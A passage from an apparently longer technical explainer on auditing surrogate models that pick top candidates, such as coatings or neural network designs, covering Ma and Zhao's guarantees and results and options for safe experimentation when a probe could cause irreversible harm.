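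With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction 4ρ of future champions will fall below the floor. With these settings, we can be 95 percent confident that at most 20 percent will. The theorem holds for any surrogate, because a poor one results in a low floor.

Ma and Zhao tested the audit on 15,625 small neural network designs whose accuracy was already known. All 12 floors held, with 3 to 10 percent of champions falling below them. They repeated the audit after changing the goal to accuracy on each of two other image collections, and all 24 new floors held too. With pools of 100, finding a design in the top 1 percent took 25 times fewer measurements than testing random designs. Including the 120 audit measurements and the 200 used for training reduced the advantage to 14-fold for a campaign of 100 designs. For a campaign of about four, the method took as many measurements as random testing.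 The advantage would be smaller against a smarter search than random testing.

Auditing random candidates would have been much less informative. The classifier-tuning results showed that surrogates with similar error rates on random candidates can have very different error rates on the candidates they select.

This audit is well suited to a direction that the training data never varied. If the surrogate gives the highest scores to coatings cured in hot ovens, those coatings become its champions, and the audit measures them. None of the tests isolated an input that had been constant in training, but the theorem holds for any training data. It does require that later pools come from the same source as the audited ones and that nobody retrains the surrogate. A laboratory that wants a single final coating should make and test that coating instead of running the audit.

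The guarantee also does not limit how bad the 20 percent may be, or ensure that the champion is close to the best candidate in its pool. Ma and Zhao prove that certifying this closeness takes a number of measurements proportional to N/ρ₀ under any audit design, where N is the pool size and ρ₀ the permitted failure rate. For pools of 100 and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, their own audit needs at least 5,990 measurements.

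### When the probe itself could do irreversible harm

All these tests assume that the laboratory can survive a bad result. If curing at 250 °C might fill the building with toxic vapour, each of the 120 audit measurements could cause that harm. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a company that cannot put a possibly unsafe driving system on the road to collect better data, so it has to learn from recordings of human drivers. The laboratory can still stay inside the support, with the same drawback as before.

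The laboratory could also raise the temperature in small steps. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Persistent Excitation Conditions* (2022) presents a controller that respects safety constraints while adding enough excitation for its parameter estimates to converge. The guarantee covers linear systems with bounded disturbances. Suppose a chemist knows that ten degrees cannot change durability by more than 5 points, and the laboratory can accept a loss of 1 point. The first step can then be at most 2 °C. With σ = 1, testing a hundred coatings at 152 °C would give the slope to within about 1 point per ten degrees. If the estimate is near zero, the oven can go to 160 °C. Testing a hundred coatings there would narrow the range to about 0.2 points and permit a step to 200 °C. But the method is safe only if the effect is linear, and the resin might begin to char at 170 °C.

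A contained test is often better. The laboratory could cure a gram of coating in a sealed chamber, where any vapour would do no harm. But all such tests use small amounts of coating, so scale is now the unvaried direction. Heat may build up in a large batch in a way it never does in a gram.

The remaining option is to ask someone, as the pessimistic agent does when it leaves any unprecedented event to its mentor. This helps if the person knows something the dataset lacks, such as the chemistry of the resin or the record of an accident at another factory. A person without such knowledge has the same gap in knowledge as the surrogate. If the laboratory has neither an informed person to ask nor a contained test to run, it must leave the oven at 150 °C or accept a risk it can estimate only from its prior.
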